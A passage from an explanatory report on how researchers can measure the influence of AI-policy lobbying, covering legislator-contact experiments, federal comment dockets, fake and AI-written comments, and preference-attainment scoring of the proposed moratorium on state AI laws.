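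Campaigns can also buy publicity. According to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, WIRED reported in 2026 that Build American AI was paying social media influencers to promote American AI and warn about China's progress. Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026), a press release from a group that campaigns against big technology companies, says that the adverts were undisclosed and that the campaign cultivated "left-of-center" influencers. If the adverts were undisclosed, this is astroturf in the strict sense, because viewers would mistake a paid message for a creator's own opinion. The press release's title exaggerates by naming OpenAI as a funder, since the OpenAI donor named in the election records is the company's president, Greg Brockman.

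News coverage can also cause support for a campaign instead of resulting from it. PauseAI's sign-ups surged after a researcher's public warning about extinction and reports of AI agents hacking companies. The group had already been campaigning for three years. It may have been well placed to recruit worried people, but its campaigning probably explains little of why they were worried that month.

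### Campaigns that aim at a decision

Some groups measure success by what officials do. In September 2025, parents who blamed chatbots for their teenagers' suicides testified to a Senate subcommittee. The next month, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to bar AI companions for minors. A count of messages sent to officials would miss any influence these witnesses had. But Hawley, who chaired the hearing, had opened an investigation into Meta's chatbots in August, so the parents may have strengthened an effort already under way.

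Artists have organised too, moving from mocking "AI slop" online to coordinated campaigns on copyright and jobs, according to IBTimes UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament* (2026). In Britain they wanted AI developers to be required to disclose their use of copyrighted work, a specific demand that researchers can check against the law. The House of Lords voted for this requirement repeatedly in 2025, and the House of Commons removed it each time. The campaign had famous supporters and heavy press coverage, but the act passed without the requirement.

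Local opponents of data centers usually count the projects they have stopped or delayed. Council minutes and planning applications make these claims easier to verify than a count of emails sent. It is harder to show that the opposition caused a withdrawal, since a developer may drop a site because it can't get enough electricity or because it prefers another site it was considering.

The industry group Build American AI had about $50 million in August 2026 and planned to start a campaign supporting data centers in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). Comparing approvals in places with and without the group's adverts would introduce selection bias, because the group has reason to spend where the outcome is in doubt.

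### Experiments on legislators

Researchers can remove selection bias by choosing at random which legislators hear from constituents. The political scientist Daniel Bergan did this in New Hampshire in a 2009 study. Supporters of a bill emailed a randomly chosen group of state legislators, who received about three emails each on average. The emails raised support for the bill by 20 percentage points. The small size of the districts may help explain why so few emails had an effect. A New Hampshire legislator represents only about 3,000 people, according to *Writing Your Representatives*.

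Bergan and Rick Cole then ran a similar experiment with phone calls during a 2011 campaign for an anti-bullying law in Michigan, which Bergan describes in *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (2015). They randomly assigned each legislator a target of 0, 22, 33 or 65 calls. A consulting firm phoned constituents, read them a short description of the bill and asked whether they would tell their legislator to support it. Those who agreed were connected directly to the legislator's line.

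In the experiment, legislators assigned to receive calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. The callers were real constituents, but a paid firm had found them, briefed them and dialled the number. The result is good evidence that a paid campaign can change votes without anyone lying.

The number of calls made no detectable difference, and neither did the legislator's party, the legislator's gender or the competitiveness of the district. These findings are weaker than they sound, because Michigan has only 148 legislators, and comparisons between small groups of them could miss quite large differences.

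Each experiment covered one bill in one state, and neither bill resembles a prominent federal AI bill. Bergan notes that the anti-bullying bill got little media coverage and that the parties had no clear positions on it, and expects smaller effects on publicised, polarising issues. Constituency size also matters. Three emails to a legislator with 3,000 constituents is one per thousand people. The same rate in a US House district would be about 760 emails from different people, and House offices already receive perhaps 3,000 messages a week.

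*Writing Your Representatives* extrapolates that changing the outcome of one vote takes about 17,000 messages in Michigan and 2.2 million in Congress, with a range for Congress from 810,000 to 17 million. Its model assumes that each message adds a little to the chance of success. But if the first few calls produced the whole effect in Michigan, sending more would achieve nothing, and the number needed to change an outcome would depend mostly on how many legislators had heard from nobody. The results probably carry over best to obscure state AI bills, of which there are hundreds every year.

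A campaign with a large mailing list could test this on Congress by picking half of the 435 House districts at random, asking only subscribers there to write in support of an AI bill, and later comparing how many members from each half had cosponsored it. If 20 percent of members would have cosponsored the bill anyway, the test would have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of about 11 percentage points. It could therefore detect an effect as large as Michigan's, but would probably miss an increase of three or four points, which would still be valuable to the campaign.

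### Letters that nobody wrote

All of these measures depend on each message representing a person. Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* describes an experiment by Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University that tested how easily AI could undermine that assumption. In 2020 they had students write left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues, including gun control and taxes. They used the letters to train GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to write more. They then sent 32,398 emails, some by students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 state legislators and compared the reply rates.

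Legislators' reply rates differed by 2 percentage points overall. The rates were nearly identical on gun control and health, but on policing, reproductive rights and taxes, the rate for the AI letters was about 4 points lower.

A reply is weak evidence that anyone believed the letter or even read it closely, since an office may send a standard response to everything. Kreps and Kriner reason, sensibly, that a busy office would not answer a clearly robotic message. The experiment also did not measure votes. Some of GPT-3's mistakes showed that a machine had written the letter, as when "Rebecca Johnson" claimed to be a single father. Current models rarely make such mistakes, so the 2020 result probably understates how well AI letters would pass as human today.

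Later work supports this. *When Detection Fails* found that 250 readers identified social media posts from specially trained models with 54 percent accuracy, barely better than guessing. Such posts are shorter than letters and give readers less evidence to judge by.

Real supporters who post AI-written messages may be a bigger problem than fully fake constituents. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) describes a hybrid campaign in which an app prompts thousands of supporters and gives each one a different message to post under their own name. Offices could identify older campaigns by their repeated template, but a check for duplicates finds nothing when every message is unique. The count of distinct people is still correct because the senders are real, but it no longer shows how much effort they made, so an office can't infer, as it once could, that someone who sent three original paragraphs cares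 about the subject.

If staff respond by trusting all mail less, honest writers lose the most. McCabe, a state legislator, writes in *Arguing with the machine* that conscientious representatives are the most vulnerable, because they will try to answer every serious-looking argument. Kreps and Kriner suggest relying more on district polls and town meetings. An office can also contact the senders, though few may answer. When a California air-quality agency wrote to about 175 people whose emails looked suspicious, five replied, three of whom said they had not sent the message, according to *Planning*.

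## Reading public comment dockets

Most federal agencies publish the comments they receive, while congressional offices rarely release their mail. When an agency proposes a rule or asks the public a question, anyone can write in, and the agency posts the replies in a docket, usually on regulations.gov. Dockets fill a gap left by lobbying filings because commenters state what they want, often with reasons.

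### Rules and requests for information

Agencies make most binding rules through *notice-and-comment rulemaking* under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The agency publishes a draft rule, invites comments, considers them and issues a final rule with an explanation. The act does not explicitly require agencies to answer comments. *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments* (Levin, 2025) explains that courts added this duty. They first treated a rule as poorly reasoned if the agency had left important objections unanswered, and in 2015 the Supreme Court said that agencies must respond to significant comments. An agency that ignores a significant comment risks losing in court. Because of this duty, investigators can trace a rule from the draft through the comments and replies to the final text.

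A *request for information* leaves much less evidence of influence than a proposed rule does. The agency asks its questions before it has a draft, has no duty to reply, and need not issue a rule afterwards. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) promised only that officials would consider comments. Respondents also had to let the government reuse their text without attribution, so an official could have copied a company's paragraph into the plan without crediting it.

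Agencies can skip the comment stage if they claim good cause. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026) describes *interim final rules*, which take effect immediately and allow comments only afterwards. GAO found that agencies issued between two and ten major rules a year without a proposed draft from 2013 to early 2025, excluding the pandemic years. The practice may spread because, according to the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists (2025), a White House memo directed agencies to repeal regulations without notice and comment. In AI policy, the lack of prior comment matters most for export controls. The Commerce Department's November 2026 chip rule was an interim final rule, so any company influence on its first version probably came before the public could comment.

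Dockets contain little direct evidence about legislation. Congress does not invite comments on bills the way agencies do on rules, and it does not have to answer letters about them. Agencies can make binding rules only under laws that Congress has already passed, and since Congress has passed no general AI law, many AI dockets are requests for information. Comments can still help researchers infer what a group wants from Congress. A company that asked the White House in 2025 to override state AI laws probably wanted the same from a bill in 2026. But companies know their comments are public, and may ask for something different in private.

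### Three answers from one docket

In January 2025 President Trump ordered officials to write an AI Action Plan. The White House's *Public Comment Invited on Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) encouraged Americans to send in policy ideas by March 15, and the administration released the plan on July 23. Several groups have analysed the comments, and their conclusions about who got what they wanted depend on what they counted.

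NITRD, the federal office that collected the replies, lists 10,068 of them after removing duplicate and irrelevant submissions. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, used AI to sort the replies for *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) and attributed 9,313 of them, about 93 percent, to individuals. Around 95 percent of those concerned AI and copyright, or roughly 8,850 submissions, which is 88 percent of the whole docket.

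The finished plan contains nothing on copyright. When the White House published the comments in April, its technology director, Michael Kratsios, cited their "huge volume" as a sign of Americans' interest in AI. The announcement's list of topics included chip manufacturing and scientific research but not copyright.

The people who replied to the docket were not a representative sample, so a count of submissions can't show that the administration ignored the public. Over 90 percent of the individual submissions were extremely short and made no substantive proposal, and about 40 percent were anonymous or used an obvious pseudonym. Some writers used a template. Tran and colleagues' study of AI dockets reproduces two near-identical letters that appear to come from this docket, one from an artist in the animation industry and the other from the owner of a small business with clients in entertainment.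 Both object that OpenAI and Google have demanded "special carve outs in copyright law".

The plan doesn't contain those carve-outs either, so the letter writers got what they literally asked for. But many of them surely wanted stronger protection, and Trump argued in the speech launching the plan that copyright enforcement should not go too far. A researcher could reasonably code the plan's silence as a defeat for artists, a defeat for AI developers or a postponed decision.

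IFP left out individuals and looked at what organisations had asked for. Its software found 4,784 recommendations in 721 submissions. The most popular topics were standards and regulation, infrastructure, and data and intellectual property. Infrastructure accounted for 1,129 recommendations, compared with 194 on export controls and 156 on open-source AI. By this count the administration seems much more responsive, since building AI infrastructure is one of the plan's three pillars.

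Counting recommendations gives an organisation with 20 requests 20 times the weight of an organisation with one. IFP also allowed a recommendation to carry several topic labels, so the topic totals overlap. It reports no error rate for the software.

The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compared the submissions with the text of the plan. It used 755 submissions from organisations and academics, the number left after subtracting IFP's 9,313 individuals from the total. The plan matched three common requests: AI education and job training, investment in data centers and energy, and cooperation between government and industry. It left out three others: guidance on copyright, a federal privacy law and guardrails for high-risk uses of AI. It also included ideas that few organisations had prioritised, such as a campaign against "woke AI".

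| What the researcher counts | Result | Apparent winner |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,068 submissions | About 88 percent concern copyright, which the plan does not mention | Nobody outside government |
| 4,784 recommendations from 721 organisations | Infrastructure is a leading topic and a pillar of the plan | Organisations that want more building |
| Themes in 755 submissions, matched to the plan | Three common themes appear and three are missing | Mixed, with some ideas from the administration itself |

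The IAPP's comparison comes closest to measuring preference attainment, but it can't separate persuasion from prior agreement. Trump's order had already set the goal of AI dominance, and the request for information listed data centers and energy among its suggested topics. Organisations that wrote in favour of both already shared the request's premise.

Researchers could better estimate a comment's influence by subtracting the recommendations that the administration had announced before the docket opened. Suppose a company made eight recommendations and five appear in the plan. If the administration had already announced four of those five in orders or speeches, the company's comment can account for at most one. Researchers would need only a dated list of earlier statements. The IAPP took a step in this direction by separating the themes that seemed to come from the administration's own priorities.

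The plan is advisory, but the White House released three binding executive orders alongside it, on data center permits, exports of American AI and "woke AI". Few organisations had asked for the third, so comments do little to explain it.

### Who brings evidence

Commenters may also influence an agency by supplying the information it uses. Some scholars worry about *information capture*, in which companies submit so much technical material that regulators come to depend on them. Tran and colleagues tested part of this idea for AI by counting the sources that different kinds of commenters cite.

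The researchers searched the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, for AI terms and got 208 results. They kept the 40 dockets, from ten agencies, that were strongly related to AI and had led to a government response such as guidance or a report. These dockets held 13,698 comments, most of which they then removed.

| Step | Comments |
|---|---|
| Collected | 13,698 |
| Removed because shorter than two pages | 10,452 |
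| Removed as unreadable files, extra attachments or duplicates | 582 |
| Analysed | 2,664 |

Individuals wrote 8,327 of the short comments, and 2,024 of the others were form letters. The researchers downloaded comments from NITRD, so the sample almost certainly includes the AI Action Plan docket, which would account for nearly three-quarters of the comments collected. So the cut mostly removes people like the artists who wrote about copyright. The cut is defensible in a study of evidence, because a one-paragraph comment rarely cites anything, but it means the results describe professional commenters and not the public.

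The choice of dockets matters as much. The researchers kept only dockets that led to a government response, which left out any case in which a group persuaded an agency to drop the subject. Such agenda control would be a large success for the group. The main statistical model also lists only 26 of the 40 dockets, so the other 14 seem to have had no comments left after the cuts.

The researchers used a language model to find every citation in the remaining comments. When tested on documents that people had marked up by hand, it found 81 to 90 percent of the citations, depending on the type of citation. The researchers then estimated how many citations each type of commenter includes in comments of equal length, allowing for differences between dockets and for organisations that comment repeatedly.

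| Commenter | Citations compared with a business comment of equal length |
|---|---|
| Individual | 0.62 times |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 times |
| Government body | 2.15 times |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 times |
| University | 2.40 times |

A business comment of typical length has about four citations, while a university comment of the same length has between nine and ten. The model implies that doubling a comment's length has a similar effect, multiplying its citations by about 2.4, so comparing raw totals would mostly show who writes long comments.

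The gap is widest for research articles, which universities cite at 7.84 times the business rate. A chart in the paper gives 8.16, but 7.84 is preferable because it follows from the coefficients in the appendix (*e* to the power of 0.348 + 1.711). The text and the chart also differ slightly for government bodies citing government sources, at 3.33 and 3.41 times, and the figure in the text again matches the appendix.

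Trade associations cite legal sources about three times as often as businesses do. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies make informal arguments and leave the legal ones to their associations. If so, judging industry only by companies' own comments understates the evidence it supplies.

Of 779 commenters, 55.8 percent cited their own organisation's work at least once, but 38 produced 2,093 of the 3,817 self-citations, or about 55 each. Those 38 were 13 civil society organisations, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. Types of commenter did not differ reliably in self-citation, so it is a habit of particular organisations rather than of any one type.

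The paper's figures show that 40.3 percent of the research cited by universities was their own, compared with 15.6 percent for businesses. This contradicts the claim in its discussion that businesses refer to their own research most often. The figures do support a narrower finding, that when businesses cited their own research, 64.1 percent of it had not yet been through peer review, compared with 38.5 percent for universities. The business figure is based on only 117 citations.

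These results count against the simple story that AI companies use dockets to overwhelm regulators with technical literature, but they don't show who influenced the regulators. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot test this, partly because many of the dockets have not led to any regulation. Citations are also only one form of evidence. Tran and colleagues mention a survey in which 115 former regulators at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) valued comments with data and technical recommendations, and a company could supply unpublished test results that would not appear in a citation count.

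The paper describes civil society organisations as "honest brokers", meaning experts who keep a range of policy options open, because they cite many kinds of sources. But the data do not record which policies a comment supports, so the method would classify a group as a broker even if it cited 50 varied sources in favour of a single ban.

### Three governments that asked

*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) examines whether governments use the comments they receive about AI, comparing consultations in the United States, Colombia and Australia. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, ran the US consultation, which covered AI models that anyone can download.

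| | United States, 2024 | Colombia, 2024 | Australia, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to reply | About five weeks | Nine days | About nine weeks |
| Replies | 326 | 73 | 510 |
| Largest group | Individuals (74%) | Academics (57.5%) | Individuals (36% of published replies) |
| Live events | None publicised | None found | 12, with 549 participants |
| What followed | A report that did not show how comments had shaped it | A final text six days after the deadline | A report linking concerns to planned actions |

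The Australian percentages come from the paper's table, whose counts add up to the 447 published replies. The paper's text gives different shares for some groups, apparently because rows were mixed up.

Aaronson and Moreno found that less than 1 percent of the population replied in each country. Almost any consultation would fall below that level, since 1 percent of Americans is more than three million people. Comparing replies per million residents is more informative. The United States and Colombia each received roughly one, and Australia about 19. Australia's consultation overlapped with a public inquiry into Robodebt, an automated scheme that had unlawfully pursued welfare recipients for debts, so the difference may reflect public anger as well as better outreach.

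The paper concludes that none of the three governments was truly responsive. The evidence is strongest for Colombia, where the final document kept the draft's structure and content and did not mark any changes that came from comments. A ministry official told the researchers that staff had incorporated relevant contributions, but no one can verify this from the documents.

The verdict seems harsh for Australia. The government set up a temporary expert group after submissions had called for specialised oversight, and it responded to named submissions, including one from the software company Salesforce. The submissions may not have influenced the decision, since the government might have wanted an expert group anyway. Likewise, the NTIA's failure to explain how it used the comments is poor practice, but it leaves open whether a comment changed an official's mind.

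### What agencies do with comments

Binding rules allow a better test of influence than consultations, because researchers can compare the draft with the final text. Early studies found little evidence that business comments gave industry disproportionate influence. Later studies had more data and reached a different conclusion, according to the literature review in Tran and colleagues. *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), by the political scientists Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, and related studies found that agencies respond to both the number and the content of comments, and that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules.

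A final rule that moves towards what businesses asked for is good evidence of attainment but weaker evidence of influence. An agency may publish a strict draft expecting to relax it, or a new president may take office between the draft and the final rule. Businesses may also be more likely to notice real mistakes, such as a deadline that no factory could meet. If the agency would have corrected the mistake no matter who reported it, the business had influence but the agency was not biased.

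Agencies often discuss a comment without acting on it. Love (2026), in *Hearing, Not Heeding*, examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and tracked changes in the binding provisions separately from changes in the *preamble*, the explanatory text in which an agency discusses comments. Roughly two-thirds of comment citations came with no responsive change to the binding text. Agencies regularly cited comments they then rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this to build a record that will stand up in court while keeping their freedom to decide.

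The two-thirds is probably not a failure rate for commenters, because some of those the agency cited without changing its text may have supported the draft. The remaining third may overstate each commenter's influence, because several may have asked for the same change and the agency may have planned it already.

Love's result does weaken any measure of influence based on the preamble, including the one in the study of corporate gifts to nonprofits.

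*When Will They Listen?*, a Mercatus Center study of highly salient rules, gives a somewhat higher rate of change. Mercatus is a research centre generally sceptical of regulation. Agencies made changes on 42 percent of the issues that commenters raised. They made changes more than half the time when commenters only wanted clearer language, and significantly less often when commenters wanted a different policy. Comments on a rule's legal basis received the most detailed replies but rarely led to a change in policy, which fits Love's account of agencies preparing for court.

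The two rates differ partly because the studies count different things. If five companies raise the same issue and the agency cites all five but changes nothing, Love's method records five citations without a change, while a count of issues records one issue without a change.

Researchers can also count the individual duties in a rule. Leahey, in *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*, argues that studies should track each clause that sets out what someone must, must not or may do, because whole documents are too coarse a unit. The one-third survival rate also provides a baseline. If two-thirds of proposed obligations disappear or change before the final rule, a trade association that objected to nine would on average see six disappear or change, even if its comment had no effect. It could report a 67 percent success rate that was entirely luck, in Barry's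 sense. A fair test would compare the obligations a group opposed with similar ones in the same rule that it did not comment on.

Who makes an argument can matter as well as its content. For *The Environmental Justice Movement and Bureaucratic Policymaking*, the political scientist Devin Judge-Lord hand-coded a random sample of 182 rulemakings. Tribal governments and community groups from polluted areas were among the least likely to have their policy demands met, but a substantive change was more likely when public interest law organisations raised the same concerns. Agencies may take those organisations more seriously because they can sue. But the organisations may also pick cases they expect to win, which could produce the same pattern without any influence.

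Much of the contact between agencies and outside groups happens before a docket opens. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) cites research documenting extensive influence by organised groups both before and during the formal comment stage. If a company persuades an agency to leave a requirement out of the draft, a study of comments will miss that influence because the omission won't appear as a change between the draft and the final rule.

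### Mass comment campaigns

Advocacy groups sometimes send agencies thousands or even millions of comments. Tran and colleagues review earlier research that found mass comments had little measurable influence on final rules. A plausible reason is that the law requires agencies to answer significant points, and 10,000 copies of one letter contain the same points as a single copy. Holm and Goodwin describe research showing that mass comments from individuals tend to contain little new information, while organised interests send huge submissions that appear aimed at "packing the record" for later lawsuits.

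The length of a company's comment is no better a guide to its influence than the number of letters in a letter-writing campaign. A company may file 800 pages mainly for a judge to read if the rule is challenged in court.

Researchers may still underestimate the effect of mass campaigns. Groups tend to organise them around the most contested rules, which an agency may have little freedom to change, so a comparison with less contested rules could hide a real effect. Campaigns might also work through politicians who oversee the agency. *Policy Influence*, another of Judge-Lord's studies, sets out a way to test for both direct influence on the agency and influence through politicians. It groups commenters into coalitions, records whether each got the outcome it sought, and compares coalitions that had mass support with those that did not.

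Mass comments are not necessarily astroturf. Judge-Lord's *Public Pressure* uses methods similar to plagiarism detection to trace millions of comments to the groups behind them. It examines whether wealthy groups use mass campaigns to create an impression of public support or weaker groups use them to draw more people into a dispute. Template letters look the same in both cases, so investigators have to find out who organised them.

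### Fake and AI-written comments

The best-documented fake comments come from the docket on the Federal Communications Commission's 2017 repeal of net neutrality, the rules that barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites. The docket received more than 22 million comments, and the New York attorney general's office found nearly 18 million of them to be fake, according to an Associated Press story (Arbel, *New York Attorney General*, 2021).

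Both sides submitted fake comments. One 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million in favour of net neutrality, and investigators could not trace another 1.6 million on the same side. Broadband for America, an industry group, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that generated more than 8.5 million fake comments for repeal, at about 50 cents each. The docket contained more fake comments for the rules than against them, and the commission repealed the rules.

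Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) reports that the industry campaign hired lead generators, companies that were supposed to recruit real supporters with rewards such as gift cards. Instead, they copied names and addresses they already held, and one used information from a data breach. Checking that each commenter existed would not have exposed these comments, because the people were real. The attorney general's office used internal documents that outside researchers would not have had, but still found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud. Three lead generators agreed to pay $4.4 million in fines.

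Those documents also show that the campaign's organisers wanted to give the commission's chairman, Ajit Pai, "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. An official who needs cover has usually already decided, so the fake comments probably did little to cause the repeal, though they may have made it easier to defend.

A more recent case involves AI, although the policy at stake was air pollution. In June 2025 California's South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for more than 17 million people, considered rules to phase out gas-powered appliances. The Los Angeles Times, in an article republished by Government Technology, reported that more than 20,000 comments against the rules came through CiviClick, which advertises an AI-powered advocacy platform. Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that a public affairs consultant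 with industry ties had hired CiviClick. The board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5.

Nobody knows how many of the 20,000 comments were fake. The agency followed up with about 175 senders, and three of the five who replied denied writing. The fake share of that group could be anywhere from under 2 percent, if everyone who did not reply was a genuine commenter, to nearly 99 percent, if none of them was. Staff had also picked messages that looked suspicious, so even an exact figure would not apply to all 20,000. CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call on California Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate AI* (2026) mentions similar allegations against CiviClick over gas infrastructure in North Carolina. CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026) reports that California legislators also asked for an investigation a month later.

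The comments' effect on the vote is as uncertain as their origin. *Planning* says that a platform "may have helped" generate the emails, but treats it as settled that they swayed the board. That is possible, since two members switching sides would have reversed the vote. But opponents of the rules included real businesses and residents, and some members may have voted no because they shared those opponents' concerns. Interviews with the seven members who voted no, or a record of their positions before the emails arrived, would be better evidence than the fact that the vote followed the emails.

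AI-written comments will also make dockets harder to study. Tran and colleagues removed short comments and near-copies (pairs more than 90 percent alike). A language model can write a three-page comment with 20 real citations and word it differently for each sender, so thousands of such comments would pass both filters. They would raise the measured evidence of whichever side sent them.

Agencies may use AI to read the comments. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) notes that the EPA had to process 700,000 comments to change a single number in an air-quality standard, and argues that agencies could use AI for such work if they document each system's purpose, testing and version. With that documentation, researchers could rerun the system on the same docket to see which comments it had passed on to staff.

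## Comparing what groups asked for with what they got

Preference attainment compares what a group wanted before a decision with the result. Evidence of what it wanted can come from a comment to an agency, a letter to a committee or an entry in Colorado's lobbying register. The IAPP made this comparison qualitatively for the AI Action Plan by listing which common requests the plan contained. Political scientists usually quantify it. Vannoni (2016), in *Studying Preference Attainment using Spatial Models*, observes that the approach has come to dominate research on interest groups without much discussion of what it can and can't measure.

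### Scoring the gain

The researcher begins by choosing an issue narrow enough to fit on one line, such as how strictly a law should limit the noise of car tyres. The two most distant positions that any group takes mark the ends of the line, at 0 and 100. The researcher then places three things on it: each group's position, the final outcome, and the *reversion point*, which is the policy that would apply if no new law passed. Usually this is the status quo. A group's gain is

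*G* = |*x* − *R*| − |*x* − *O*|

where *x* is the group's position, *R* is the reversion point and *O* is the outcome. The gain is positive if the law moved closer to what the group wanted and negative if it moved away.

The tyre example comes from a real EU law. Manufacturers wanted no tightening, which put them at 0, the reversion point. Environmental groups wanted a limit of 71 decibels for all car tyres, which put them at 100. The final limits ranged from 70 to 74 decibels depending on the tyre's width, and an official who had worked on the law placed that outcome at 75. The manufacturers' gain is |0 − 0| − |0 − 75| = −75, and the environmental groups' gain is |100 − 0| − |100 − 75| = 75.

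Older studies often left out the reversion point and measured only the distance between a group's position and the outcome. In *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially*, Bernhagen, Dür and Marshall (2014) compared several versions of the score and found that including the reversion point changes which groups appear successful, but how it is included makes little difference.

### The moratorium on state AI laws

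In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* reports that Senator Ted Cruz rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money, to satisfy Senate rules about budget bills. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who opposed the ban, agreed with Cruz to shorten it to five years and exempt certain state laws. The deal then collapsed, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision.

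The simplest scale for this issue is the number of years a federal statute would block state AI laws. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) describes the moratorium as the top priority of major technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, so these companies belong at 10 years. The privacy group EPIC, which called the provision "dangerous" in *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025), belongs at 0.

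If the five-year compromise had become law, both sides would have ended up five years from what they wanted, so a measure of distance alone would score them equally. The formula gives the companies a gain of 5 and EPIC a loss of 5, because the law would have moved from 0 towards the companies' position.

The actual result is more awkward. No ban passed, so the reversion point and the outcome are both 0, and the formula gives both sides a gain of exactly zero. It rates a 99–1 vote as a draw. A researcher who measures from the House text instead gets a rout:

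| Starting point | Companies (want 10 years) | EPIC (wants 0 years) |
|---|---|---|
| No federal ban (0 years) | 10 − 10 = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| House text (10 years) | 0 − 10 = −10 | 10 − 0 = 10 |

The status quo and the House text are both defensible starting points. Comparing the outcome with the status quo shows whether the law changed, and comparing it with the House text shows how each side did after the House vote. Press reports that called the later vote a loss for Silicon Valley implicitly used the House text. Neither comparison shows influence, because nobody observed what would have happened without each group's lobbying.

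### The end date and the scale

The fight continued after July 2025. In December, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and again used broadband money as leverage over states. An executive order can't repeal a state statute. EPIC argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, and it has contested every federal preemption move since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Because the order is not a statute, it scores zero on a scale that counts years blocked by statute.

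That seems wrong, because the order and a federal lawsuit were among the pressures on Colorado before it replaced its AI act. An alternative scale could measure federal pressure on states, from 0 (states regulate AI freely) to 100 (a ten-year statutory ban). The scores on this scale are illustrative, and another coder might choose quite different ones.

| Study ends in | Latest event | Years blocked by statute | Pressure on states |
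|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Senate removes the moratorium | 0 | 0 |
| December 2025 | Trump signs the order | 0 | 25 |
| Late 2026 | Colorado has replaced its act, and Congress has passed no preemption law | 0 | 30 |

Because the status quo is at 0 and the companies are at the top of both scales, the companies' gain equals the number in each cell, and EPIC's gain is the negative of that number. On the first scale the companies never gain anything. On the second they gain almost a third of what they wanted within 18 months, without Congress passing a law.

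A third scale, the number of state AI laws that companies must obey, gives a different result again. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* counted nearly 100 state AI laws in force at the time of the vote and nearly 1,000 more proposals. Illinois and California have since added laws, so on this scale the lack of a federal ban has left companies worse off than they were in mid-2025. The formula treats the reversion point as fixed, but in this dispute it was moving.

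The choice of end date will continue to affect results into 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the midterms but thinks a federal standard could follow. A study that stops now could record a complete victory for EPIC shortly before Congress overturns it.

### Bills that trade one thing for another

A single line can represent groups' positions on a yes-or-no moratorium, but not on the bills that came after it. The Obernolte–Trahan draft of June 2026 would freeze state laws on AI development for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that it would also require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reports that it would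 also write some existing federal programmes into law.

Suppose a company wants ten years of preemption and no audits, and a draft with three years of preemption and required audits becomes law unchanged. On a preemption scale of 0 to 100, the company gains 30. If a coder places the audits at 60 on a similar scale of strictness, the company loses 60. The plain average is −15, a defeat. If the company cares three times as much about preemption, the weighted average is (3 × 30 − 60) ÷ 4 = 7.5, a modest win. Whether the company won or lost therefore depends on the weights, which outsiders rarely know.

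Dür makes the same point about lists of issues. A group that succeeds on only 20 percent of its issues looks weak, but it may be quite influential if those are the ones it cares about most.

Software doesn't remove these choices. Carvão, Adler and colleagues built a tool that scores AI policy texts on five goals: safety, national security, civil rights, competition and industrial policy (*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, 2026). They state that any such framework contains value judgements about what to measure and how to weight it, and they publish their own judgements so that users can disagree. They also warn that general-purpose language models give different scores depending on the model and the prompt, so anyone who uses a chatbot to score an AI bill should report how much the scores vary.

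### Bluffing

Groups have reasons to ask for more than they want. A trade association that would be content with three years of preemption might demand ten, hoping for a compromise near its real goal.

Exaggeration changes the measured gain only when the outcome goes further than the group really wants. If the outcome is three years, an association placed at 10 has a gain of 10 − 7 = 3. Placed at its true position of 3, it has the same gain, 3 − 0 = 3. If Congress enacts five years, the measured gain is 10 − 5 = 5, but the true gain is only 3 − 2 = 1, because the association got two years more than it wanted.

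Bluffing distorts two common shortcuts far more. If the association asks for ten years but wants three, and the law provides three, a researcher who measures only the distance between the request and the outcome would record a gap of seven years instead of zero. A researcher who reports the share of demands achieved would record 30 percent instead of 100.

The distance measure also understates the influence of groups with sincere but extreme positions. Dür describes a method called *paired comparisons*, in which researchers judge, for every pair of actors, whose position was closer to the final decision. In a study of the 1992 climate convention, this method gave the United States much less influence than the EU or Japan, which Dür suspects is due to its bias against extreme positions. An AI safety group that demands a ban on superintelligence would lose almost every such comparison, even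 if its campaigning had changed the law a lot. The method also becomes laborious as the number of groups grows, since 28 groups make 378 pairs.

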